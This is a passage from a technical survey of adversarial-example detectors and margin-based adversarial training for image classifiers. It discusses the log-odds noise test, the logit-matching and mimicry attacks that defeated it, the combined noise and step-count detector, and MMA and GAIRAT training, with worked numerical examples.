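A positive value means that the noise has cost the predicted class some of its lead over z. A small loss is normal, since noise makes most pictures harder to classify, but its usual size depends on the two classes. A network may confuse dogs with cats more readily than dogs with ships. The designer therefore records the mean μ_{y,z} and the standard deviation s_{y,z} of the change over the training images of class y, and standardises:

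S_z(x) = ( G_z(x) − μ_{y,z} ) / s_{y,z}.

Each ordered pair of classes has its own mean, standard deviation and threshold τ_{y,z}, so there are 90 sets of these values for CIFAR-10 and 999,000 for ImageNet. The designer sets the thresholds on held-out images so that the test wrongly rejects less than about 1% of natural ones. The test flags x if S_z(x) reaches τ_{y,z} for any class z. To correct the label, the defender returns the class z for which S_z(x) exceeds τ_{y,z} by the most.

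Roth and colleagues also trained a logistic regression for each predicted class, using all the standardised scores as input. It recovered the true label more accurately than the simple rule, but it has to be trained on adversarial examples. In their main experiments, they used several kinds and strengths of noise, with 256 draws of each, and decided whether to flag the input by a vote across the results. Using only the best kind, with fewer draws, was about ten times as fast and not much less accurate.

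Roth and colleagues explained the drift by looking at the network's last layer, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of features. To change the prediction from the true class to a wrong one, an attacker needs to move the features in the direction of the difference between the two classes' weights. Adversarial perturbations moved the features much further in this direction than random noise of the same size did. They conjectured that such a perturbation is finely tuned to one input, so noise partly undoes its effect.

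Like the vote, the test depends on curvature. If every logit were a linear function of the input, the effects of v and −v would cancel, and G_z would be zero for both natural and adversarial inputs. For a smooth classifier and weak Gaussian noise, G_z is roughly half the noise variance times the sum of the second derivatives of D_z. Fawzi and colleagues' detector is based on a similar quantity.

### A three-class example

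Suppose a network classifies pictures as cats, dogs or ships. It receives a natural picture of a dog and a picture of a cat that an attacker altered with PGD, and it labels both "dog". The numbers in this example are invented.

| Picture | Cat logit | Dog logit | Ship logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural dog, no noise | 3 | 9 | −4 |
| Natural dog, average with noise | 3.5 | 8 | −3 |
| Altered cat, no noise | 2 | 14 | −6 |
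| Altered cat, average with noise | 4 | 10 | −3 |

For the natural dog, the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" rise by 1.5, from −6 to −4.5, and those of "ship" rise by 2, from −13 to −11. For the altered cat, the changes are 6 and 7.

Suppose that on natural dogs the change for "cat" has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the change for "ship" has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.5. The natural dog's standardised scores are then 0.5 for "cat" and 0 for "ship", and the altered cat's are 5 and 2. With thresholds of 2 for "cat" and 2.4 for "ship", the test accepts the natural dog. It flags the altered cat because its "cat" score is 3 above the threshold, and corrects the label to "cat".

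Without standardisation, choosing the class with the largest change would have given "ship". A vote among the noisy copies would probably have kept the wrong label, "dog", because its score still exceeds that of "cat" by 6 on average.

### The reported results

Roth and colleagues tested the detector against PGD with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, the smallest budgets at which almost every attack succeeded. On five ImageNet networks, the detector caught 99.6% to 99.9% of adversarial examples and wrongly rejected 0.3% to 1.9% of natural images. On CIFAR-10, only the largest of three networks reached the 99% detection rate highlighted in the paper.

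Roth and colleagues then tested an attacker who knew about the defence. This attacker ran PGD on the average loss over 100 noisy copies of the input, using the same kind of noise as the defender, so that the wrong label would survive the noise. This follows expectation over transformation and Carlini and Wagner's attack on dropout. They also tried computing gradients through the test itself, but that worked less well. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with the share of natural images rejected in brackets. "Corrected accuracy" is the share of adversarial examples that ended up with the right label.

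| Network | Ordinary PGD detected | Corrected accuracy | Informed attack detected | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 99.1% (0.2%) | 92.7% | 71.4% (4.5%) | 56.0% |
| 7-layer network | 95.0% (0.8%) | 89.5% | 75.5% (2.8%) | 56.6% |
| 4-layer network | 93.8% (1.4%) | 67.6% | 81.3% (4.1%) | 56.5% |

From these results they concluded that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it. The table already gives some reason for caution, because more than a quarter of the informed attacks on the best network went undetected. The corrected accuracy of 56.0% was also close to the 55.2% that a wide ResNet trained on adversarial examples achieved against ordinary PGD, although that network was less accurate on natural images.

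### Whether adversarial examples are close to the boundary

Roth and colleagues checked whether their test was just detecting inputs near the decision boundary. They estimated each input's distance to the boundary using DeepFool, with an added binary search to land exactly on the boundary. Adversarial examples were slightly farther away on average, with a mean L2 distance of 0.37, compared with 0.27 for natural images.

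A second measurement agrees with this. On the straight line from a natural image to its adversarial version, the true and wrong classes tied on average 43% of the way along, leaving 57% on the far side. If the boundary were flat, the ratio of the two margins would match the ratio of these two parts, about 0.75. The margins of 0.27 and 0.37 have a ratio of 0.73.

Because the attacks were different, these results seem to contradict the 2017 defences' premise that adversarial examples lie unusually close to the boundary. Cao and Gong's vote did best against Carlini-Wagner examples, which usually lie just past the boundary, whereas Roth and colleagues measured PGD examples, which usually lie farther in. Tramèr and colleagues later made the same distinction, describing Carlini-Wagner examples as abnormally close to the boundary and PGD examples as abnormally confident. A smaller PGD budget would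 presumably have given a distance below 0.37.

A detector that rejected inputs with small margins would therefore have done worse than chance on these PGD examples, since it would have tended to reject the natural images first. The log-odds test still detected them because noise moves an input in many directions, while the margin depends only on the nearest boundary point. Roth and colleagues mapped the average probability of the true class on planes through the natural image and its adversarial version. The adversarial example lay in a narrow cone, with regions on either side where the true class was more probable. Such an input can be farther from the nearest boundary than a natural image, yet adding noise can still move it towards its true class.

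### Why the standard attacks failed

Tramèr and colleagues defeated the test in 2020 after working out what an adversarial example needs to pass it. If the lead of the predicted class y over another class z is Z_y − Z_z, the statistic G_z is the lead without noise minus the average lead with noise. They described these two parts as separate scores, one for the classifier's confidence and one for its response to noise, and observed that each standard attack gets at least one of them wrong.

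The table continues the invented example, with "cat" as the true class of the altered pictures. The last two columns use the same mean, standard deviation and threshold as before.

| Input that the network labels "dog" | Lead over "cat" without noise | Average lead with noise | Lead lost | Standardised score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural dog | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Accepted |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 | 4.1 | Rejected |
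| PGD | 12 | 6 | 6 | 5 | Rejected |
| PGD averaged over noise | 15 | 10 | 5 | 4 | Rejected |
| Logit matching averaged over noise | 6 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Accepted |

The Carlini-Wagner example has only a tiny lead, and noise puts "cat" ahead. PGD produces an example with an abnormally large lead, much of which disappears under noise. Roth and colleagues' informed attacker averaged PGD over noise, which makes the label more stable, and in the invented example more stable than the natural dog's. But the objective still rewards confidence without limit, so the lead without noise is again abnormally large and the test still rejects the input.

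The successful attack aims for ordinary logits instead of extreme ones. Tramèr and colleagues picked a natural image x_t from another class and used PGD to minimise

‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖²,

the squared distance between the logits of the adversarial example and those of the chosen image. This "logit matching" adapts a 2016 method for imitating a network's internal features. It gives the adversarial example about the same confidence as a natural image.

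They ran it on a wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 with the original code and budget of 8/255, and it fooled the classifier every time. With one source of noise, the test detected 17% of the attacks, compared with the 71.4% that Roth and colleagues had reported for their informed attacker. With ten sources, the test detected only 10%, even though it needed thousands of noisy copies per image. Each added source is another chance to reject a natural image, so the designer has to loosen the thresholds to keep the false positive rate fixed.

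Matching the clean logits does not control how the logits respond to noise. Tramèr and colleagues therefore also averaged the same objective over noisy copies of the input, and the detection rate fell to 0%, below the false positive rate. Roth and colleagues had averaged over noise too, but without changing the objective. Tramèr and colleagues considered the test similar in spirit to another 2019 detector, which requires an input to be both stable under noise and close to the decision boundary.

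The original claim for this test was not high enough to raise suspicion. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) compared the claims for 14 detectors with what the best robust classifiers achieved at half the perturbation budget. This test was one of only two whose claims did not exceed the classifiers' results. Its claimed robust accuracy was at least 66% at 8/255, while the best classifier achieved 79% at 4/255.

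### Retraining the detector

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently developed a very similar attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019), and they also asked whether a better detector could use the same information. They replaced the formula and its thresholds with a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units, which took as input the image's logits and the average logits of its noisy copies. Such a network can reproduce the original test exactly and can also learn to recognise other oddities in the logits.

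The neural detector outperformed the original test on attacks that weren't designed to evade it, especially when the noise was weak. With the weakest noise tested and a false positive rate of 1%, the neural detector caught 97.8% of adversarial examples, while the original test caught 38.2%.

Their "logit mimicry" attack copies the average behaviour of a class instead of one image. For a target class t, let h_t be the average logits of the natural images that the classifier assigns to t, and let h′_t be the same average with noise added to the images. The attack minimises

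0.25 · ‖Z(x′) − h_t‖ + 0.75 · ‖Z(x′ + v) − h′_t‖

over many draws of the noise v. The first term keeps the confidence normal and the second does the same for the response to noise. Hosseini and colleagues ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images and a ResNet-56 classifier, again with a budget of 8/255. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%, for Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 13 brightness steps.

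| Attack | Original test | Neural detector |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss | 99.9% | 100% |
| The same attack, averaged over noise | 48.8% | 93.5% |
| Logit mimicry | 2.2% | 1.6% |

At the other three noise strengths, both detectors caught less than 1% of the mimicry examples. The middle row supports Tramèr and colleagues' explanation. Averaging over noise helped the attacker somewhat against the original test, but it left unusual logits that the neural detector still recognised.

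Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector on mimicry examples, and it caught 62.7% of them, possibly because the attack steers every example towards the average of its target class, while natural images vary around that average. They next added the new detector's loss to the attack, so that PGD searched for an input that the classifier would mislabel and the detector would accept. The detection rate fell to 1.7%, and the classifier still mislabelled every example.

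Finally, they repeated the cycle 25 times, each time attacking the current detector and then training it further on 1,000 of the new adversarial examples and 1,000 natural images. The finished detector caught 83.1% of ordinary mimicry examples, but only 2.9% of those from a new attack aimed at it. The extra training had improved detection of old attacks without making new ones noticeably harder.

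The mimicry examples also lacked the drift that the original test depends on. When noise was added to PGD examples made with the Carlini-Wagner loss, the true class was the most probable over a range of noise levels. This differs from what Roth and colleagues saw on their 7-layer network, so it probably varies with the network or the attack. The true class was never the most probable for noisy mimicry examples, so a defender who flagged one for some other reason could not recover its label by adding noise.

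Hosseini and colleagues concluded that logit statistics cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their experiments strongly support this for an ordinary classifier at this budget, especially together with the results of Tramèr and colleagues on a different network. But Hosseini and colleagues retrained only the detector, so the conclusion may not hold for a classifier whose logits are harder to manipulate.

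### Detectors on adversarially trained classifiers

Tramèr and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. They expected logit matching to fail on an adversarially trained network, because earlier work had found it hard to alter an image so that such a network gives it the logits of an image from another class. They left open how well the log-odds test would work on such a network, and whether a different attack could defeat the combination. For example, an attacker might control only how far the wrong class's logit exceeds the others, instead of copying every logit.

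*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) reported that adversarial training alters a network's features even for inputs far from the training images. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that the largest logit and the logit gap tend to be smaller in these networks. A designer would therefore have to measure all the means, standard deviations and thresholds again for such a network. The smaller gaps could make an overconfident adversarial example stand out more, but an attacker would also need less confidence to make an example look natural.

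*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an answer, but for a different detector, which combines two scores. For the first, small auxiliary networks reconstruct the features of earlier layers from those of the last layer, and large errors concentrated in a few layers count as suspicious. The second resembles the log-odds test but uses learned image transformations instead of random noise. It measures how much the output changes relative to the change in the features.

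They attacked the complete system on CIFAR-10 with PGD at a budget of 8/255, using an objective that rewarded a wrong label and penalised a high detector score. An attack succeeded only if it produced both a wrong label and a score below the threshold. At a false positive rate of 5%, the system withstood 20.7% to 23.4% of attacks with an ordinary classifier, depending on the weight of the penalty, and 93.3% to 93.6% with an adversarially trained one.

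This large improvement fits the expectation that a detector is harder to evade when the classifier is robust, but it is not yet strong evidence of security. The percentages cover only images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The white-box test of the combination used one form of attack with three penalty weights, and Yun and colleagues say that stronger attacks on the detector remain to be tried. With the heaviest penalty, relaxing the threshold until the detector rejected 20% of natural images raised the figure by only 0.1 points, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from the detector. No published experiment appears to have tested the original log-odds test on a robust classifier against an attacker who adapts to both.

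### A medical version in 2026

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) applied a noise test to ordinary classifiers of chest X-rays, brain scans and photographs of the retina. Each classifier gives a single probability of disease. The detector adds Gaussian noise eight times, takes the median change in that probability, and flags the image if that median is more than twice the standard deviation found for natural images. Averaged over three networks and four standard attacks, it detected 94.8% of adversarial examples and wrongly flagged 3.0% of natural images.

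The set-up favoured the detector because the iterative attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, which left images near the boundary, where noise has the most effect. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska wrote that nobody could design an adaptive attack on the method, but they did not try one. They cited neither Roth and colleagues nor the attacks that defeated the log-odds test.

An attacker might not need logit matching to evade a test that measures probabilities. The log-odds test penalises excessive confidence because it uses logits, which have no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. If an attack raises the logit for "diseased" to 8 and noise then halves it to 4, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982. An attack that continued well past the boundary could therefore pass as a stable natural image.

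## 2019 to 2020: Requiring both stability under noise and closeness to the boundary

An attacker can move an input so far past the boundary that noise no longer changes its label, and a test for stability alone then accepts it. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) keeps such a test and adds a second one for closeness to a boundary, which attacks the incoming image and rejects it if the attack needs too many steps to change the label.

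Earlier defences treated an input near a boundary as suspicious because minimum-distance attacks stop there, but Yu and colleagues treated closeness as evidence that an image is natural. Roth and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this, since natural images were slightly nearer to the boundary than PGD examples.

### How a natural image can be both stable and close

Natural images usually keep their label under random noise, but a tiny adversarial perturbation can change it. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) explained why in *Robustness of classifiers*. They proved that if the decision boundary is flat or has little curvature, the distance to it in a random direction is roughly √d times the margin, where d is the input dimension. For a standard ImageNet input, √d is about 388.

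Suppose such an input has an L2 margin of 0.3 and the boundary is flat. An attacker can reach the boundary by changing every pixel value by about a fifth of a brightness step. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps per value, has a typical length of 39, which is 130 times the margin, but it changes the label with a probability of only Φ(−3), or about 0.1%.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard also considered an attacker who can choose the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. The distance to the boundary in that direction is about √(d/m) times the margin. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions, the attacker has to move only about ten times the margin, much less than the distance required with random noise.

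The claim that natural images lie close to boundaries needs separate support. Yu and colleagues cited theoretical work, including that of Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*. Its argument rests on the isoperimetric inequality, which limits how small the surface of a region can be for a given volume. If a classifier assigns less than half of the space of possible images to a class, then a random image of that class is either already misclassified or within L2 distance ε of another class's region, with probability at least

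1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

where U is the highest density that the class's images reach anywhere in the space. If the images were spread evenly over all possible pixel values, U would be 1, and the probability at ε = 1 would be 99.3% for any number of pixels.

Real images are not spread evenly. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, compared the same pictures at several resolutions and found that each class occupies an exponentially shrinking share of the space as the resolution rises. U then grows exponentially, and the bound guarantees nothing at small distances. But they also found in experiments that adversarial examples become easier to make at higher resolution, for both ordinary and more robust networks. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion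 than allowing any wrong label, and the difference shrank as the resolution rose. Yu and colleagues' premise therefore has good experimental support for large pictures, although the theorem they relied on does not establish it.

### The three tests

Let h(x) be the list of class probabilities that the network gives for x. The detector computes three numbers:

1. **Change under noise.** Add Gaussian noise v and compute Δ = ‖h(x) − h(x + v)‖₁, the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. If noise changes two probabilities from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8 and 0.2, Δ is 0.2.
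2. **Targeted step count.** Choose another class, run PGD towards it, and count the steps K_t until the network predicts that class.
3. **Untargeted step count.** Run PGD away from the predicted class and count the steps K_u until the label changes to anything else.

The detector rejects an image if any of the three numbers exceeds its own threshold. On ImageNet, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, and the defender's attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.03. The targeted attack used a step size of 0.005 and up to 200 steps. The untargeted attack needed a step size of 0.2 and up to 1,000 steps, because the network's confidence on ordinary pictures was so high that its gradients were tiny.

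Yu and colleagues first attacked the noise test alone, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and a ResNet-101. When the attacker ignored the test, Δ was high enough to separate the adversarial examples perfectly from natural images. An attacker who penalised Δ brought it into the natural range after about 100 steps. But making the images stable also moved them away from the boundary, so K_t began to rise above its natural range at about the same point. After 400 steps, the middle parts of the K_t distributions for adversarial and natural images hardly overlapped.

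Yu and colleagues inferred from this that the tests conflict for an attacker, who must move an image deep into the wrong region to pass the noise test but keep it near the region's edge to pass the step counts. Natural images pass both tests, but they expected that an attacker could not make an adversarial image do the same.

This does not follow from geometry alone, because in the flat-boundary example the mirror image passes any pair of tests that the original input passes. Suppose a defender requires a margin from 1.28 to 2.5, where the lower limit keeps the chance that noise changes the label to 10% or less. The detector then accepts every point on the wrong side with a margin in that range, and the defender cannot reject those points without also rejecting natural images with the same margins on the right side.

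The defence therefore works only if the wrong side of a real boundary looks different from the right side. Earlier studies had measured curved boundaries, which suggests that the sides do differ, but it was unclear whether the difference is large enough to leave an attacker no acceptable point.

### An attack with four terms

To test the full detector, Yu and colleagues built a white-box attack that minimises

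λ·L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4.

- L_1 is low when the network assigns the chosen wrong label. Instead of demanding a probability of 1, it copies the natural image's probabilities and swaps those of the true and wrong classes.
- L_2 is the average Δ over random noise, so lowering it helps to pass the first test.
- L_3 covers the targeted count. For each other class, the attacker simulates one gradient step towards it and rewards inputs for which that single step nearly changes the label.
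- L_4 does the same for the untargeted count, with one simulated step away from the wrong label.

The swap in L_1 avoids a flaw in Roth and colleagues' informed attack, which rewarded unlimited confidence. L_3 and L_4 replace the step counts, which are whole numbers and so have no useful gradient. The weight λ was 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10, which kept the success rate against the unprotected classifier close to 100%. The other three terms were unweighted.

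The attacker's L-infinity budget was 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps, which is often enough to distort the image visibly. Yu and colleagues used two versions of L_1, one based on the usual PGD loss and one on the Carlini-Wagner loss. They also tried several learning rates, which control how far the attacker's optimiser moves at each step.

### The reported detection rates

On ImageNet, with thresholds that rejected 20% of natural images, the detector caught at least 49.0% of the adversarial examples in every version of this attack. A detector that rejected images at random would have caught 20%. Feature squeezing, which compares the network's output before and after simple changes such as smoothing, caught at most 0.3% of the examples from an attack adapted to it. The table gives the detection rates for each test alone and for all three together, all at a false positive rate of 20%.

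| Attack loss | Learning rate | Noise | Targeted count | Untargeted count | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.4% |
| PGD | 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 61.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 15.4% | 68.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 4.2% | 71.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 3.9% | 80.9% |

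As the learning rate rises, the attack gets better at passing the noise test and worse at passing the targeted count test. Yu and colleagues took this as evidence of a real trade-off between passing the two tests. The combined detector sometimes does worse than its best single test, because each test needs a looser threshold to keep the total share of natural images rejected at 20%.

Their plot of the four terms during the PGD attack seemed to support this. After 50 steps, L_2 had returned to its low starting value, so the attacker had beaten the noise test, but L_3 remained high. This optimiser therefore did not find a point satisfying both conditions, though such a point may still exist.

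The untargeted count contributed almost nothing against targeted PGD attacks, but Yu and colleagues considered it crucial against untargeted ones, for which the worst detection rate was 53.8%. It also took 4.5 of the about 5 seconds needed to test a natural ImageNet picture, while the noise test took less than 0.1 seconds.

On CIFAR-10, the lowest detection rate at 20% false positives was 37.4%, against the Carlini-Wagner loss with a learning rate of 0.001. The noise test and the targeted count showed the same trade-off as before. At that learning rate, the noise test alone caught 42.2% of examples and the targeted count caught 9.8%. At a learning rate of 0.1, the noise test caught 1.2% and the targeted count caught 97.1%. The untargeted count caught no examples at any setting.

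Yu and colleagues acknowledged that CIFAR-10 violates both of their assumptions. Their VGG-19 network could tolerate noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the ImageNet network. They also expected natural CIFAR-10 images to be farther from a boundary because they have far fewer pixels. They recommended the detector only where natural images are both stable under noise and close to a boundary. They also acknowledged that its false positive rate of 20% was relatively high. When they reduced it to 10%, the worst detection rate fell to 26.4% on ImageNet and 18.7% on CIFAR-10.

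Even if the reported detection rate of 49% is accurate, it gives little protection against an attacker who has a copy of the detector, because they can test each candidate privately and submit only those that pass. One of the NeurIPS (2019) reviewers asked what would stop an attacker from generating images until one got past the detector.

Another reviewer asked for a test against the boundary attack, which uses only the classifier's decisions, and questioned how the original attack approximated the gradients of L_3 and L_4. The paper's supplement includes experiments on both points. The boundary attack made much less progress when the detector included the step counts. Computing the gradients of L_3 and L_4 properly took 31 seconds per image instead of 14 and left the worst detection rate on ImageNet at 53.6%, so the approximation was probably not what had limited the original attack.

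The same reviewer thought the results were weaker than those of robust networks. Yu and colleagues compared their detector with an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.03. The detector caught 84.0% of examples from the strongest PGD attack they tried, at a false positive rate of about 10%. The network labelled 45.8% of adversarial examples correctly. Correct labels are more useful than rejections, but the larger problem with the comparison is that it depends on how good each attack was.

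### Faults in the original evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues examined the detector in 2020 because its design makes it hard for an attacker to write a single objective. They thought the closeness test was a real addition and would have stopped OptMargin, the attack that had defeated Cao and Gong's vote, but they doubted the evaluation for two reasons.

One problem was the loss, which had four terms, three of them sharing a fixed weight. Balancing even two terms is often difficult. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that L_1 dominated and that the terms meant to evade the detector therefore had little influence on the result. If so, the apparent trade-off between the tests could come from poor optimisation instead of geometry.

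The other was an odd gap between the two versions of the attack. In one setting with a budget of 0.1, the version with the PGD loss succeeded 8.5% of the time and the Carlini-Wagner version more than 32%. These losses normally give results within a few percentage points of each other. The explanation was in the source code, which followed the raw gradient. Standard L-infinity PGD uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every step has the same size. The length of the PGD loss's raw gradient can be close to 1 when two classes are almost tied, but is often 0.00001 or less when the network is confident, so an attack that starts from a confident prediction barely moves. The designers told Tramèr and colleagues that they had left the sign out intentionally.

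Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, later measured how much such choices can matter. They applied one component of the detector, which measures how much the network's decision changes around an input, to a CIFAR-10 network. They first attacked 100 images using 50 steps of PGD without taking the sign of the gradient, with a perturbation budget of about 0.03. Robust accuracy was 77%, but the attack was still making progress on 74% of the images when it stopped. After they restored the sign and doubled the number of steps, robust accuracy fell to 1%.

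This re-test covers only one component, and Yu and colleagues had already said the noise test was weak on its own. But the re-test does show that the original form of PGD could make a very weak defence look strong. In the same experiments, an adversarially trained network kept 48% robust accuracy under standard PGD, which is close to the 45.8% in Yu and colleagues' comparison and supports that figure.

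### Searching between the original and a confident adversarial example

Tramèr and colleagues dropped the four-term loss and looked directly for an input that is stable under noise but still near the boundary. They began with 100 steps of standard PGD, which gave an adversarial example x′ deep inside the wrong region. They then considered the points on the straight line between the original image x and x′:

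x_α = α·x′ + (1 − α)·x.

The interpolated point is the original input at α = 0 and the confident adversarial example x′ at α = 1. Just past the boundary, the label is wrong but noise easily changes it, so the point fails the noise test. Near x′, the label is stable under noise, but the defender's attack needs too many steps to change it, so the point fails the step-count test. The attacker looks for a point in between that passes both tests.

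The first version of the search tried 1,000 evenly spaced points. Each trial ran the whole detector, including its internal attack, so a single adversarial example took several minutes, and the search sometimes missed an acceptable point that a finer search would have found. The later version therefore used binary search. If the midpoint of the current interval is too far from the boundary, the search moves closer to it, and if the midpoint is too sensitive to noise, the search moves farther away. If the midpoint fails both tests, the attacker generates a new x′ and starts again.

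The search works only if the label becomes stable before the step count gets too high. Otherwise, every point on the line would fail at least one test, and the claim that an attacker cannot satisfy both would be correct, at least along that line. In practice, the search almost always succeeded. It reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector rejected none of the adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues achieved this under the original threat model, without allowing larger changes.

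The search is also an answer to the reviewer's question about repeated attempts. The attacker doesn't need the detector's gradient and only has to know which test a candidate failed. Having two tests makes the search more efficient, because the attacker can tell from the failed test which way to move.

### Step count and distance

The detector used the number of steps as a substitute for distance, but the two can differ greatly when PGD steps along the gradient itself rather than its sign. For a network with two classes, the gradient of the untargeted PGD loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the predicted class. Suppose the logit gap is 4, so that 1 − p is 0.018. Multiplying all the logits by three leaves the boundary and every input's distance to it unchanged, but raises the gap to 12 and lowers 1 − p to 0.000006. Even though the logits now change three times as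 fast, the first step is about 1,000 times shorter, so the attack needs many more steps to cross the boundary.

K_u therefore measures confidence as much as distance. This accounts for the large step size and the limit of 1,000 steps on ImageNet, and for the test's failure on CIFAR-10, where the network was so confident about natural images that changing their labels took too many steps. An attacker can also lower the count by making the prediction less confident without moving the input closer to the boundary. The targeted count is less affected because its loss has a large gradient when the target class has a low probability, though the length of each step still varies from one input to another.

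With the sign of the gradient, each step would change nearly every pixel value by the same amount. The number of steps times the step size would be an upper bound on the L-infinity distance to the other class. The estimate would still be coarse, because at a step size of 0.005 the defender's attack could reach its limit of 0.03 in six steps. Smaller steps would measure the distance more finely but take longer.

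Tramèr and colleagues thought the standard form of PGD would probably have made the detector more effective, but did not test it. They also left open whether logit matching, which had defeated the log-odds test, would defeat this detector too. The experiments therefore show that the published detector fails, but they do not rule out every combination of a noise test with an accurate measure of distance.

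However, even an exact measure would leave the gap in the flat-boundary example. The defence's premise that natural images lie close to a boundary also helps the attacker, because the closer an image is to the boundary, the smaller the change needed to reach its mirror image. For an image to be accepted, the defender's own attack must be able to change its label by altering each pixel value by at most 0.03. Doubling that change to reach the mirror image would alter each value by at most 0.06, well inside the budget of 0.1.

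## From 2018: Using distance to the boundary during training

Yu and colleagues' detector measured an input's distance to the boundary after the attacker had altered it, so the attacker could search for an altered input at a distance the detector would accept. A designer can also use distance during training, to move the boundary away from the training examples. The trained classifier labels every input without screening it, but an attacker has to change an input more to get a wrong label.

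Most of this work builds on adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues established as the standard method in 2017. At each training step, the designer runs PGD on a batch of images and updates the network on the attacked versions. The aim is to find network weights θ that minimise

average over training examples (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y; θ) ].

Every image has the same budget ε, usually 8/255 in the L-infinity norm on CIFAR-10. According to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), a training step with the usual ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. A common variant, TRADES, trains on natural images and adds a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions for an image and its attacked version.

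### A separate budget for each example

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) argued in *MMA Training* that one budget cannot suit every image. If an image has a margin of 2 brightness steps and the budget is 8, PGD produces a point far beyond the boundary, and the update lowers the loss there. The network may still mislabel that point afterwards, and the boundary near the image may not have moved, or may even have moved closer.

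They proved a more exact version of this, using the logit gap as the loss. If the budget equals the image's margin, a successful update increases the margin. If the budget is smaller, the update increases a lower bound on the margin. If it is larger, the update increases only an upper bound, which does little to protect the image.

Their method, Max-Margin Adversarial (MMA) training, therefore gives each image a budget equal to its current margin. It minimises

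Σ over correctly classified i of max( 0, d_max − d(x_i) ) + β · Σ over misclassified j of loss(x_j, y_j),

where d(x_i) is the margin and β sets the balance between the two sums. With d_max at 12 brightness steps, an image with a margin of 5 adds 7 to the first sum, and an image with a margin of 12 or more adds nothing. Misclassified images have no margin to enlarge, so the network first has to learn their labels.

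To enlarge a margin, the designer finds the nearest boundary point and lowers the loss there, which moves the boundary outwards and leaves that point inside the correct region. Ding and colleagues approximated the nearest point by running PGD and then searching the line between the original image and PGD's output for where the label changes. They also trained partly on natural images, because training only on boundary points made the loss so flat that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

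Ding and colleagues measured the L2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images. After ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images still had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. Ordinary adversarial training had pushed some margins beyond 2.5 without increasing those of many of the most fragile images.

Under PGD attacks with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, an MMA network with d_max = 32/255 had a robust accuracy of 47.2%, compared with 46.5% for ordinary adversarial training at 8/255. TRADES did better than both, with 52.9%. At an attack budget of 16/255, MMA had a larger lead over ordinary adversarial training, with 18.9% against 12.3%. MMA training was also much less sensitive to its main setting. Ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 24/255 fell to about 10% accuracy, no better than guessing, while MMA training with d_max = 32/255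 still labelled 84.4% of natural images correctly.

### Weighting examples by step count

In *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT), Jingfeng Zhang, Zhu, Niu and colleagues (2020) used the same perturbation budget for every image but gave more weight to images near the decision boundary. They had found that even large networks could not fit all their adversarial training examples within 100 passes through the data. As training progresses, more images resist the attack, and these easy cases can dominate the updates.

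It estimates nearness by the number of PGD steps κ needed to change an image's label, much as Yu and colleagues' detector did. With at most K steps, the weight is

w = ( 1 + tanh( λ + 5 · (1 − 2κ/K) ) ) / 2,

where tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and λ shifts the whole curve. The table uses K = 10 and λ = 0, the settings in the main experiments, for a batch of three images.

| Steps to change the label, κ | Input to tanh | Weight | Share of the batch's total weight |
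|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (already misclassified) | 5 | 0.99995 | 66.7% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 33.3% |
| 10 | −5 | 0.00005 | 0.003% |

The first image counts about 22,000 times as much as the last, so the network learns almost nothing from images that withstand the attack. Step counts are meaningless early in training, so the designer gives all images equal weight at first, for 60 of the 120 passes in the main experiments.

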